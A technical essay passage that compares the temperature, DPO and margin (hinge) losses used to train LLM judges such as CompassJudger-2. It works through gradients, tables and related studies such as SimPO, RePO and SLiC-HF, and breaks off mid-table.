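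In the CompassJudger-2 loss, the temperature changes the gradients and therefore the weights, so the finished judge can give different verdicts from one trained without it. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) distinguishes its method, which trains the weights and the temperature together, from standard temperature scaling, which works on a fixed model.

### Whether the loss sharpens the distribution

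At τ = 5, the softmax inside the temperature loss flattens the probability distribution, lowering a verdict's probability from 95% to 64%. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss as "effectively sharpening the probability distribution around the ground truth token", which is backwards for this softmax.

The description fits the trained model better. With two possible verdicts and τ = 5, the loss at a gap of 2.94 is 0.44, compared with 0.05 for ordinary cross-entropy. Training has to widen the gap fivefold, to 14.7, to reduce the loss to 0.05. At temperature 1, that gap gives the judge's verdict odds of about 2.5 million to 1. With τ = 0.5, the loss reaches 0.05 at a gap of 1.47, which gives the verdict a probability of only 81% at temperature 1.

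The table gives the learning signal for two verdicts.

| Gap Δ | Probability of the right verdict | The same inside the loss at τ = 5 | Signal at τ = 0.5 | Signal at τ = 1 | Signal at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.12 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.176 |
| −2.94 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.99 | 0.95 | 0.129 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.88 | 0.000000004 | 0.00005 | 0.024 |

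At τ = 5, the signal is weaker than that of cross-entropy until the gap reaches about 2.5, where the judge is 92% sure of the right verdict, and stronger beyond that. The loss therefore corrects wrong verdicts more slowly, but it keeps widening the gap on right ones long after cross-entropy has nearly stopped. Whether a judge ends up sharper than under cross-entropy depends on how many of its gaps exceed 2.5 and how long training continues.

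When labels disagree, the loss has a definite minimum. Suppose 90% of the labels for a certain kind of pair favour one verdict. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the judge gives that verdict a probability of 90%. The temperature loss is lowest when q is 90%, which at τ = 5 means odds of 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1, at temperature 1. If the temperature loss is added to ordinary cross-entropy instead of replacing it, the combined loss is lowest at a probability of about 95%. The judge's confidence therefore depends heavily on how Zhang and colleagues combined the losses, which is uncertain.

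Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also argue, more generally, that cross-entropy with a training temperature has the same minimum as ordinary cross-entropy, up to a rescaling of the finished model. They add that fine-tuning makes too few updates to reach that minimum, so the two methods produce different models in practice.

Experiments on image classifiers support the idea that a high training temperature enlarges the logits. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, on the 100-category CIFAR-100 dataset. Its logits grew much faster at high temperature than in the baseline. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) found that the logits divided by the temperature ended training at a similar size in most of their settings. The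 undivided logits must then have grown roughly in proportion to the temperature.

For language models, the evidence comes from training temperatures below 1. Li and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss, GEM, to keep a model's outputs varied. Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that its gradient is that of cross-entropy at a training temperature below 1, multiplied by that temperature so that the factor 1/τ cancels. They fine-tuned six models with GEM and with ordinary cross-entropy, then measured how much several answers to the same prompt overlapped on two sets of writing tasks. GEM gave less overlap in all 12 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap score on short stories fell from 22.6 to 11.5. Quality, as graded by another language model, dropped by 0.1 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Training at a low temperature thus gave these models flatter output distributions, as the argument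 predicts, but neither team tested temperatures above 1.

### With two verdicts, the loss is DPO

If the sum contains only the right verdict v⁺ and the wrong verdict v⁻, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(log p(v⁺)/τ) gives

q(v⁺) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(log p(v⁺) − log p(v⁻))/τ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ)) = σ(Δ/τ).

The loss is then

L_temp = −log σ(Δ/τ),

which is the reference-free DPO loss with β = 1/τ. The two are equal at every gap, including their overall scale, so they also have identical gradients.

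Under this reading, CompassJudger-2 compares one logistic loss at two values of β. The DPO version uses β = 0.1, and the temperature version uses τ = 5, which is equivalent to β = 0.2. The larger value doubles the gradient at a gap of zero, from 0.05 to 0.10. It also separates wrong verdicts from right ones slightly more. At 95% confidence, the gradient for a wrong verdict is 1.8 times that for a right one, compared with 1.3 times at β = 0.1. Both values are well below the cross-entropy value of β = 1.

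The two versions averaged within half a point of each other on the judge benchmarks, which is unsurprising if they are the same function. The result should not be read as a comparison of a contrastive method with a temperature method.

### When the sum covers the whole vocabulary

The formula in the paper sums over y′ without restriction, which would normally mean every token in the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues say they applied the DPO loss only to the candidate answers and the margin loss to the ten largest logits, but they do not state which tokens they used for the temperature loss.

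The choice matters because a high temperature inflates small probabilities, and a vocabulary contains many of them. The numbers in this example are assumed, not measured from CompassJudger-2. Suppose the judge gives "A" 95% and "B" 5%, and each of 150,000 other tokens has a log-probability of −20. Together those tokens hold only 0.03% of the probability. At τ = 5, each adds e^(−4), or 0.018, to the denominator.

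| Tokens | Contribution at τ = 1 | Contribution at τ = 5 | Push on the logits at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" (right) | 0.95 | 0.99 | up 0.20 |
| "B" (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.55 | down 0.00004 |
| 150,000 others, together | 0.0003 | 2,747 | down 0.20 |

Nearly all of the downward push falls on tokens the judge would almost never write. The push on "B" is about 1,800 times smaller than the 0.071 it receives when the sum covers only the two verdicts. The loss is 7.9 instead of 0.44, and most of it is unrelated to the choice between "A" and "B".

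The gap between the verdicts can still grow, because the logit of "A" rises. But the push on that logit is almost the same whatever probabilities the judge assigns. If "A" had 5% and "B" had 95%, the push would again be 0.20. The loss would therefore give hardly any extra weight to wrong verdicts.

The model's internal state also moves towards the vector for "A" and away from an average of the vectors for nearly all other tokens, rather than away from the vector for "B" alone. If "A" and "B" have similar vectors, this can raise both logits, so part of the training goes into making a verdict letter likely at a position where one is already likely.

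The result does not depend on the exact value of −20. At a log-probability of −40, the other tokens still contribute about 50 to the sum, compared with 1.5 for the two verdicts together. Their total contribution would shrink to 1 only if their log-probabilities fell to about −60. If the sum covered only the ten most likely tokens, the eight non-verdict tokens would contribute 0.15 at a log-probability of −20, and the loss would be close to the two-verdict version.

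Sampling at high temperature makes the same effect visible. With the assumed numbers, a judge sampled at temperature 5 would write "A" or "B" only 0.06% of the time. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports testing a range of finished models at sampling temperatures from 0.5 to 5. For most, the share of valid outputs held steady up to 1.5 and then collapsed. At 5, Qwen3-4B produced essentially no valid outputs.

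The whole-vocabulary version offers only weak protection against likelihood displacement, even though it includes the tokens that could gain probability. If a stray token such as a lower-case "a" took 55% of the probability, it would contribute 0.89 to a softmax denominator of more than 2,700 at τ = 5, so the loss would barely push it down. With "A" at 40%, the upward push on "A" would be 0.20, compared with 0.6 from ordinary cross-entropy.

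### Training temperature and accuracy

Few studies examine temperature as a training setting, and *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (2025) describes its effect on learning as poorly understood. Most of the experiments use image classifiers with 10 or more categories, where spreading the gradient over many wrong answers can matter. That effect can't occur with a two-way verdict, which has only one wrong answer.

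Agarwala and colleagues tested a wide range of temperatures and found that the best one depended strongly on the type of network. For one image network, the best temperature was about 0.1 with batch normalisation, a technique that standardises the values inside a network, and about 100 without it. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, a temperature of about 3.3 raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.5% to 77.4%. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, average accuracy was highest near the usual temperature of 1. This is the closest of their tests to a judge's two-way decision, although the network was small and they trained it from scratch.

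In their experiments, the best learning rate (the size of each training step) rose in proportion to the temperature. Comparing temperatures at a fixed learning rate therefore mixes the effect of a flatter softmax with the effect of smaller steps. Zhang and colleagues report one learning rate and one temperature for CompassJudger-2.

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained models at eight temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and tested them all at 1. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 reached 74.6% accuracy with τ = 1, 78.2% with τ = 10 and 70.4% with τ = 0.1. They attribute the poor results at low temperature partly to early training, when concentrating on the hardest wrong class can push a network that has learned little in a bad direction.

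The benefit disappeared when Xuan and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer already trained extensively on other images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed between 89.1% and 90.8% at all eight temperatures and was highest at τ = 1. A judge built from Qwen2.5-Instruct resembles this transformer more than it resembles the untrained ResNet. But part of the stability may come from the optimiser, Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients and so largely cancels a constant factor such as 1/τ. In CompassJudger-2, the temperature applies to one token among hundreds that keep their ordinary loss, so no optimiser could cancel it in the same way.

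High temperature may also change what a network learns. Masarczyk and colleagues found that it led image networks to represent their categories in fewer dimensions. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet used 128 dimensions instead of 947. The final layers of such networks were less useful for classifying unfamiliar kinds of images but more useful for detecting that an image was unfamiliar. The effect was small in a network that started training with small logits. No one has reported a similar test on judges.

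A low training temperature did not hurt language models' accuracy. When Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned three mathematical language models, GEM's average success rate matched or exceeded cross-entropy's in eight of nine comparisons. The largest gain was from 54.2% to 59.0%, on a set of competition problems. These models had to write whole solutions, so the result is weak evidence about a single verdict token, but it gives no reason to prefer a temperature above 1.

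### A temperature in the Bradley-Terry loss

Scalar reward models can use a temperature too. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, train a model that scores each answer by combining several summaries of its text. They divide the difference between the two scores by a temperature before applying the logistic function:

p = σ( (r⁺ − r⁻)/τ ).

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and dispreferred answers. This is the two-verdict temperature loss applied to scores, but with much milder temperatures than in CompassJudger-2. The temperature is 1.3 for a model built on Qwen3-4B and 1.2 for those built on Qwen3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini.

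The loss also multiplies −log p by a focal term, (1 − p)^γ, which reduces the weight of pairs the model already ranks correctly. For the Qwen3-8B settings, τ = 1.2 and γ = 0.7, the temperature alone would raise the learning signal at a score gap of 2.94 from 0.050 to 0.066. The focal term then cuts it to 0.019. At a gap of −2.94, the combined signal is 0.83. Together, the two changes concentrate training on wrongly ranked pairs more than the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss does, whereas a temperature above 1 alone concentrates it on them less.

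A scalar reward model can also offset the temperature by learning larger scores, since nothing fixes their scale. Multiplying every score by 1.2 cancels a temperature of 1.2, so a value this close to 1 probably matters mainly through the size of early training steps. Miao and colleagues do not test this, because their comparisons change how the model summarises an answer and keep the loss the same. AdaJudge's higher scores on judging benchmarks are therefore not evidence for the temperature. Skywork's developers did compare a temperature-adjusted Bradley-Terry loss with the ordinary one for their reward models.

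## The margin mapping: a hinge loss with a required gap

The margin mapping pushes the model with constant strength until the gap reaches a set size γ, then stops. The DPO mapping and the two-verdict temperature mapping both follow the same logistic curve, so their push fades as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 10 and made the margin loss their default for CompassJudger-2.

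### The formula and its gradient

With v⁺ for the right verdict and v⁻ for the wrong one, the loss is

L_margin = max(0, γ − log p(v⁺) + log p(v⁻)) = max(0, γ − Δ).

The hinge loss measures how far the gap falls short of γ. In the February example the gap is 2.94, so with γ = 10 the loss is 7.06. If the label had marked B as the better answer, the gap would be −2.94 and the loss 12.94. As the gap grows, the loss falls in a straight line to zero at γ and then stays at zero, and this bend in the graph gives the hinge loss its name.

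The loss has a slope of −1 when the gap is below γ and 0 when it is above, so the learning signal is either 1 or 0. A verdict that is wrong with 95% confidence gets the same signal as one that is right with 95% confidence, whereas cross-entropy gives the wrong one a signal 19 times as large.

The gap Δ equals the difference between the two verdicts' logits, z(v⁺) − z(v⁻), because the softmax sum cancels. When Δ is below γ, the loss pushes the right verdict's logit up and the wrong verdict's logit down, each with strength 1, and does not directly push any other token's logit. The hinge is therefore as open to likelihood displacement as the DPO mapping. For pairs of whole judgments, the softmax sums do not cancel, because the tokens follow different texts and have different sums.

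### What a margin of 10 requires

Since the gap is the logarithm of the odds, a gap of 10 means that the right verdict is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the wrong one, which with two verdicts is a probability of 99.995%. A judge that gives the right verdict a probability of 99.9% has a gap of 6.9, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is still at its full size there.

How demanding this requirement is depends on how large the gaps are before training. In the audit of yes-or-no verifiers in *Memory Is a Derivation*, the median gap was about 23, and a hinge at 10 would have had no effect on verdicts with gaps that large. CompassJudger-2 measures its gaps after written reasoning that supports the right verdict, so many of them may also start large. In that case, the loss trains mainly on the minority of judgments that the reasoning leaves unsettled. If most gaps start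 at 3 or 4, the loss pushes equally on nearly every judgment. CompassJudger-2 does not report the distribution of its starting gaps.

### Ten logits instead of two

The formula includes only one wrong verdict, but Zhang and colleagues write that they applied "margin loss on the top 10 logits", meaning the ten tokens the judge rates most likely at the verdict position. If the right verdict is among them, its logit must exceed each of the other nine by at least 10. This makes the loss a multi-class hinge, the usual extension of the hinge loss to more than two options. They do not say whether the loss is the sum, the average or the largest of the nine shortfalls from that gap.

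The choice can change the training substantially. Suppose the judge gives "A" about 95% and "B" about 5%, and eight other tokens each have a log-probability of −8, or 0.03%. The log-probability of "A" is 2.94 higher than that of "B" and 7.95 higher than that of each of the eight others, so all nine tokens are inside the margin.

| Way of combining the shortfalls | Loss | Push on "A" | Push on "B" | Push on each other token |
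|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 23.5 | up 9 | down 1 | down 1 |
| Average | 2.6 | up 1 | down 0.11 | down 0.11 |
| Largest only | 7.1 | up 1 | down 1 | 0 |

When the loss sums the shortfalls, eight ninths of the downward push falls on tokens the judge would hardly ever write. If those tokens each had a log-probability of −20 instead, they would already be more than 10 below "A" and add nothing to the sum, so the sum would equal the largest shortfall.

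Including ten tokens lets the loss push down a stray token, such as a lower-case "a", that gains probability during training. The sum and average versions do this once the token enters the top ten, and the largest-only version does it once the token is the strongest rival. The DPO version of CompassJudger-2 covered only the candidate answers, so it lacked this protection. The paper's comparison of the margin and DPO losses therefore changes both the set of tokens and the shape of the loss, and either could explain a difference in scores.

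### From support vector machines to SLiC-HF

The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, a family of classifiers from the 1990s. They draw a boundary between two classes and are trained to keep every example at least a set distance from it. Examples beyond that distance don't affect the boundary. The method also penalises large weights, because doubling all the weights doubles every example's margin. Without the penalty, a correct classifier could meet any required margin just by growing its weights.

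Verdict tokens have less of this problem, because a gap of 10 always means the same odds. A scalar reward model has it because nothing fixes the scale of its scores.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, brought the hinge to language models trained on human preferences. Their loss for a preferred text y⁺ and a dispreferred text y⁻ is

L = max(0, δ − log p(y⁺ | x) + log p(y⁻ | x)) − λ log p(y_ref | x).

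With the margin δ set to 1.0, the preferred text has to be only about 2.7 times as likely as the other for the hinge loss to reach zero. The second term is a regulariser, which limits how far training can move the model. It is the cross-entropy on a known good text y_ref, weighted by λ, and it doesn't require a frozen copy of the starting model. CompassJudger-2 also combines a margin loss with a regulariser, in its case SFT on the filtered judgments.

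Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. It generated eight summaries per post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranker sorted them into pairs. The ranker was a judge that took two summaries and output "A" or "B". It agreed with human raters on 73.2% of held-out pairs. The ranker chose the model's summaries over human-written ones 85.5% of the time after hinge training, compared with 45.0% after SFT alone and 65.4% after further SFT on the best of the eight samples.

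This measure favours the hinge-trained model, because the same ranker chose its training pairs. But human raters also preferred that model. In a four-way comparison on 100 posts, they picked its summary 73% of the time and the summary from the model given further SFT 5% of the time. The hinge-trained model's summaries were longer, averaging 37.5 words against 28.3, but it still led when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. None of these comparisons tests the hinge against a logistic loss.

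### A target inside a logistic loss

Researchers also use the word "margin" for a logistic loss with a number m subtracted from the gap:

L = −log σ(Δ − m).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "margin loss" and describes it as ensuring a minimum gap between the two rewards. Its learning signal is σ(m − Δ), the ordinary logistic signal shifted by m, so unlike a hinge's signal it never reaches zero. The signal is 0.5 when the gap Δ equals the target m, and 0.05 when the gap exceeds the target by 2.94.

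*Llama 2*, the 2023 report on Meta's chat models, used this form for a scalar reward model and set m according to how strongly annotators preferred one answer. In Lambert's example, two answers rated 5 and 2 have a margin of 3. If the reward model's scores for them differ by 2.94, the margin raises the learning signal from 0.05 to 0.51. *Llama 2* reports that the margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference in quality, and that a larger margin improved it further. It also drove the scores towards two extremes. Meta removed the term from its next reward model because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvement shrank as the training data grew.

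For chat models, the best-known example is SimPO, which drops DPO's reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the loss as

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻ | x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. With β = 2 and γ = 1, both within their usual range, the target is an average difference of 0.5 per token. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes the push from this loss as lasting until the difference reaches γ/β. In fact the push is still at half strength there, which adds to that paper's concern that such a target drives logits to extremes whether or not the preferred text is true.

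The target γ helped in SimPO's tests, though by varying amounts. Setting it to zero lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo, from 21.5% to 16.8% for one Mistral-7B model and from 32.1% to 30.9% for another. As γ increased, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly kept rising, but the win rate rose and then fell. The average log-probability of the preferred responses also dropped as γ increased. A judge only has to rank answers, so it may tolerate a larger target than a chat model, which has to write them.

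Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add a pair-dependent target, m, to DPO. In their main experiments, m is the logarithm of the difference between the two texts' quality scores. For movie reviews, the scores run from 0 to 2, so m is negative whenever they differ by less than 1. A difference of 0.1 gives m = −2.3 and lowers the starting value of the logistic factor from 0.5 to 0.09, while the largest possible difference raises it only to 0.67. The offset therefore works mostly by reducing the gradient on pairs with similar scores.

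Amini and colleagues found that the offset version of DPO gave better trade-offs than DPO between positive sentiment and divergence from the starting model, most clearly with only 5,000 training pairs. The evidence is weaker for summaries. The offset version beat DPO between 48% and 62% of the time on 100 prompts at each of five sampling temperatures, and only the 62% result is clearly above chance.

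As *SLIME* (2026) explains, DPO's implied reward can grow without limit when the labels for a pair never disagree. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared distance between the gap and a target. Unlike a hinge loss, it therefore pushes the gap back down when the gap exceeds the target.

### RePO: replacing the logistic with a hinge

In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) test replacing SimPO's logistic loss with a hinge. Their loss is ReLU(γ − M), or max(0, γ − M), where M is the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities. They drop β because it only scales the logistic loss's gradient and sets how gradually that gradient fades around the target γ.

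Wu and colleagues first argue that the hinge is a limiting case of SimPO. If γ is the required value of M, SimPO's signal for a pair is β · σ(β(γ − M)). As β grows, the σ factor approaches 1 when M is below γ and 0 when M is above it. The β multiplying it grows without limit, so SimPO's gradient approaches the hinge's only after division by β. They omit this factor because, they argue, the Adam optimiser largely cancels constant factors. At β = 10, the value they used for SimPO in their main comparison of the two losses, the σ factor is already down to 0.05 for a pair whose M is 0.3 above γ.

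Wu and colleagues also argue that the hinge is the best convex stand-in for counting errors. A count of wrongly ranked pairs jumps from 1 to 0 as M passes zero and has no useful slope. On a limited range of M, the highest convex function that stays at or below this count is a hinge with its bend at zero, multiplied by a constant. This is correct for a single pair, but they conclude that training with the hinge is guaranteed to reach the solution with the fewest errors, which does not follow when many pairs share one model. If an update moves M from −10 to −6 for one badly wrong pair and from 1 to −1 for three correct pairs, the total hinge loss falls from 10 to 9 while the number of errors rises from one to four. RePO's loss also differs from the function in the proof because its bend is at γ, which is usually above zero.

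The practical argument is stronger. Pairs whose gap exceeds γ no longer affect the update, so training concentrates on pairs the model has not yet separated by γ. Wu and colleagues tested this on instruction-tuned chat models with the same setup as SimPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

| Starting model (win rate, %) | DPO | SimPO | SLiC-HF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
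| Llama-3-8B | 40.2 | 43.8 | 26.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, pairs ranked by a stronger reward model | 48.2 | 55.6 | 33.9 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.3 | 30.2 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.4 | 72.4 | 65.1 | 73.6 |

RePO beats SimPO each time, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Standard errors on this benchmark are around 1.4 points, so the hinge is at least as good as the logistic loss here, but its advantage is uncertain. SLiC-HF also uses a hinge but does far worse. It uses total instead of average log-probabilities and adds the SFT term. In SimPO's tests, removing the division by length cut the win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, so how a method measures the gap can matter more than which loss function it applies to the gap. CompassJudger-2 compares single tokens, so total and average log-probabilities are the same there.

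The hinge weights all pairs below γ equally, so Wu and colleagues also built RePO++, which keeps SimPO's logistic weighting for pairs below γ and gives pairs above it no weight. They report that RePO++ wins in most settings, but it beats plain RePO in only six of the twelve comparisons they list.

### Margins that vary by example

A fixed γ requires the same gap for an obvious choice as for a close one. Llama 2's ratings are one remedy, but they need extra work from annotators. Later methods estimate the right margin for each pair and nearly always use it as a target inside a logistic loss.

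*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sets the target gap according to an estimate of preference strength. This improved the reward model when applied to all the data, but helped little when applied only to the strongest preferences, because the gaps there were already large. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) uses the reward model's own confidence to set the target gap and reports better accuracy without human ratings.

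*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recomputes each pair's target while training chat models. Pairs with a large gap get a higher target and pairs with a small gap get a lower one, and a penalty keeps the targets from drifting too far apart. If the target starts at 1, raising it to 1.5 for a pair with a gap of 3 increases the signal from 0.12 to 0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 for a pair with no gap reduces the signal from 0.73 to 0.62. This shifts training towards pairs the model already ranks well, the opposite of what a hinge does. Sun and colleagues reason that small gaps often come from unreliable labels, but small gaps may equally come from hard pairs with correct labels, from which a judge has the most to learn.

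Adding the method to SimPO raised the average score on two chat benchmarks for all four models tested, by 2.1 to 5.8 points. To check whether the method helps by resisting wrong labels, Sun and colleagues flipped some of the labels in Mistral-7B's training data. The gain over SimPO was 2.1 points on the original data, 1.4 with 10% of labels flipped and 1.6 with 20%. The method still helped, but the gain should have grown with the number of wrong labels if the benefit came mainly from resisting them.

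Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, work on scalar reward models, initially for role-play. Their Act-Adaptive Margin uses the fact that a reward model built on a language model can still assign probabilities to text:

M = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x),

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − M) + α · L_SFT.

The difference in log-probability between the two answers, M, becomes the required difference between their scores r⁺ and r⁻. When the language model gives the preferred answer a higher probability, M is positive and r⁺ must exceed r⁻ by at least M. When it gives the other answer a higher probability, M is negative and the requirement is looser. The SFT term, with α = 0.01, preserves the model's ability to generate text, on which M depends. If the gradient also passes through M, training without this term could lower the loss just by making the dispreferred answer more likely.

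The next table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B models. The role-play figures exclude a separate step in which the reward model labels extra data for itself.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Bradley-Terry loss | Margins from GPT-4o | Act-Adaptive Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, consistency with the character's knowledge | 56.5 | – | 68.6 |
| Role-play, attractiveness of the character | 55.1 | – | 66.4 |
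| RewardBench | 87.4 | 88.2 | 90.5 |
| JudgeBench | 66.8 | 66.2 | 68.1 |

Part of the role-play gain comes from the SFT term. Without it, the adaptive margin reaches 65.0% and 61.5%, still well above the Bradley-Terry loss. Gains on the general benchmarks are smaller and uneven. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 66.7% on coding but fell from 85.7% to 75.0% on maths. Margins that GPT-4o assigned directly did not help there, so the usefulness of a pair-specific margin depends on how well it is estimated. Fang and colleagues did not test a hinge or a judge that writes verdicts.

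### Choosing γ

For a verdict token, γ sets the confidence at which training on a pair stops.

| γ | Required odds | Probability of the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2.94 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 4.6 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

If γ is too small, training on a pair stops early. At γ = 0, a pair stops contributing to the loss as soon as the right verdict is slightly ahead, and a small change in the prompt could put it behind again. The pair starts to count again if updates from other pairs, which change the same weights, push its gap back below γ.

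If γ is too large, few pairs ever reach the required gap, so the loss stays linear for almost all of them. Training then pushes as hard on verdicts the judge has long got right as on its mistakes, and wrongly labelled pairs keep their full influence throughout. In RePO's tests on chat models, the average gap kept growing with γ, but the win rate peaked at a moderate γ and then fell.

A value of γ that works for one kind of gap may not work for another. RePO's range of 0 to 1 is for average log-probabilities per token, and SLiC-HF's 1.0 is for total log-probabilities over a whole summary, so neither helps in choosing γ for a verdict token.

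The share of training pairs past γ is easier to compare. In Wu and colleagues' run with γ = 0.4, it rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400 of 467. A developer training a judge could first measure the starting model's gaps. If 95% of pairs are already past γ, the hinge will train on only the remaining 5%. If almost none are past it by the end of training, γ is not acting as a cut-off. A share that starts low and passes half during training is a reasonable first aim, but that suggestion rests on one chat-model experiment. The developer should use accuracy on held-out pairs to choose between candidate values of γ. With ten logits, a pair is past the margin only when the right verdict's logit exceeds each of the other nine by at least γ.

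The margin can also change during training. Wu and colleagues lowered γ steadily from 1.0 to 0.2 over one pass through the data and got better results than with a fixed γ. Keeping it high throughout (1.0 to 0.8) or low throughout (0 to 0.2) did worse. They suggest that a model needs strong updates early, and that a lower margin later limits overfitting.

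## Comparing the three losses at the same gap and on the same scale

The learning signal, the size of a loss's slope with respect to the gap, puts the three losses in the same units. For a judge whose only possible verdicts are "A" and "B", the signals are

baseline cross-entropy: σ(−Δ),

DPO: β · σ(−βΔ),

temperature: (1/τ) · σ(−Δ/τ),

margin: 1 if Δ < γ, and 0 if Δ > γ.

The table gives their values at the settings Zhang and colleagues chose for CompassJudger-2, with each loss acting alone at the verdict.

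| Gap Δ | Probability of the right verdict | Baseline | DPO, β = 0.1 | Temperature, τ = 5 | Margin, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.055 | 0.120 | 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.071 | 1 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 1 |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 0.000006 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0 |

Cross-entropy has a large gradient on wrong and undecided verdicts and almost none on settled ones. Its gradient at a gap of −2 is about 2,600 times its gradient at 8. That ratio is only 1.8 for the DPO loss and 3.6 for the temperature loss, whose gradients are weak and fairly even across verdicts. At a gap of zero, the margin loss has a gradient 20 times that of the DPO loss and 10 times that of the temperature loss. The margin loss's gradient stays constant until the gap reaches 10, then drops to zero.

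These differences add up over a batch. Suppose 10 of 100 judgments are undecided, with a gap of zero, and the other 90 are settled, all with the same large gap. The next table shows the share of the total signal that comes from the 10 undecided judgments.

| Gap of the 90 settled judgments | Baseline | DPO | Temperature | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.4% | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| 12 | 99.99% | 19% | 40% | 100% |

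The margin loss is either the least or the most selective of the four, depending on whether the gaps for settled judgments fall below or above γ. Telling which case applies to CompassJudger-2 requires knowing its gaps.

### Strength and shape

Dividing each signal by its strength, meaning its value at a gap of zero, leaves only its shape. For the rows of the first table, in order, the DPO loss then gives 1.10, 1, 0.85, 0.62 and 0.46, and the margin loss gives 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Up to a gap of 8, the shapes differ by a factor of 1.6 at most, while the strengths differ by a factor of 20. A benchmark comparison at these settings therefore mixes the effect of how the signal varies with the gap with the effect of how much weight training gives the verdict. If the margin version does better, a DPO loss multiplied by 20 might have done just as well.

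Summing the margin loss over nine competing tokens would widen the difference further. The magnitude of its gradient on the right verdict's logit could then reach 9, which is 180 times that of the DPO loss at a gap of zero.

The paper can also be read as adding each loss to cross-entropy, but the imbalance would remain. At a gap of −2, the DPO loss would raise the total signal from 0.88 to 0.94, and the margin loss would raise it to 1.88. At a gap of 8, the totals would be 0.03 with the DPO loss and 1.00 with the margin loss. On wrong verdicts, adding the DPO loss would barely change the signal, while adding the margin loss would more than double it. The margin loss would also keep training the judge on verdicts where cross-entropy has almost no effect.

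The gradients on the model's weights have the same ratios. By the chain rule, each one is the signal multiplied by the gradient of the gap, and the gradient of the gap is the same for every loss, given the same judge and example. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, checked this on a chat model. At the first training step, where every gap relative to the reference model is zero, the measured gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2% while β varied by a factor of 20.

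### How much of the difference Adam removes

Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by 20 would leave the step unchanged if Adam didn't also add a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Kruzhilov calculated that in one DPO run on Qwen3-4B, this constant would have halved the first steps at a β of about 0.0000007. At ordinary values of β, from 0.01 to 0.2, Adam cancels the scaling almost completely.

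That result is for a DPO loss alone. CompassJudger-2 adds the verdict loss to an SFT loss on the reasoning tokens, and β doesn't affect the SFT gradient. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write the gradients of many training methods as a sum over tokens, with a coefficient on the gradient of each token's log-probability. For SFT the coefficient is 1 at every token. The margin loss has a coefficient of 1 on the right verdict and −1 on the wrong one, so the verdict has about as much weight as any reasoning token. At a gap of zero, the DPO loss has coefficients of 0.05 and −0.05.

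We can roughly estimate how much the verdict loss contributes to a typical training step. Let R be the ratio of the margin loss's typical gradient size to the SFT loss's, on the same weight. Suppose the two gradients are uncorrelated and every gap is zero, so the DPO gradient is 0.05 times the margin gradient. In units of the learning rate, the verdict loss then contributes R/√(1 + R²) to a typical step with the margin loss, and 0.05R/√(1 + (0.05R)²) with the DPO loss.

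| R | Contribution with margin loss | Contribution with DPO loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
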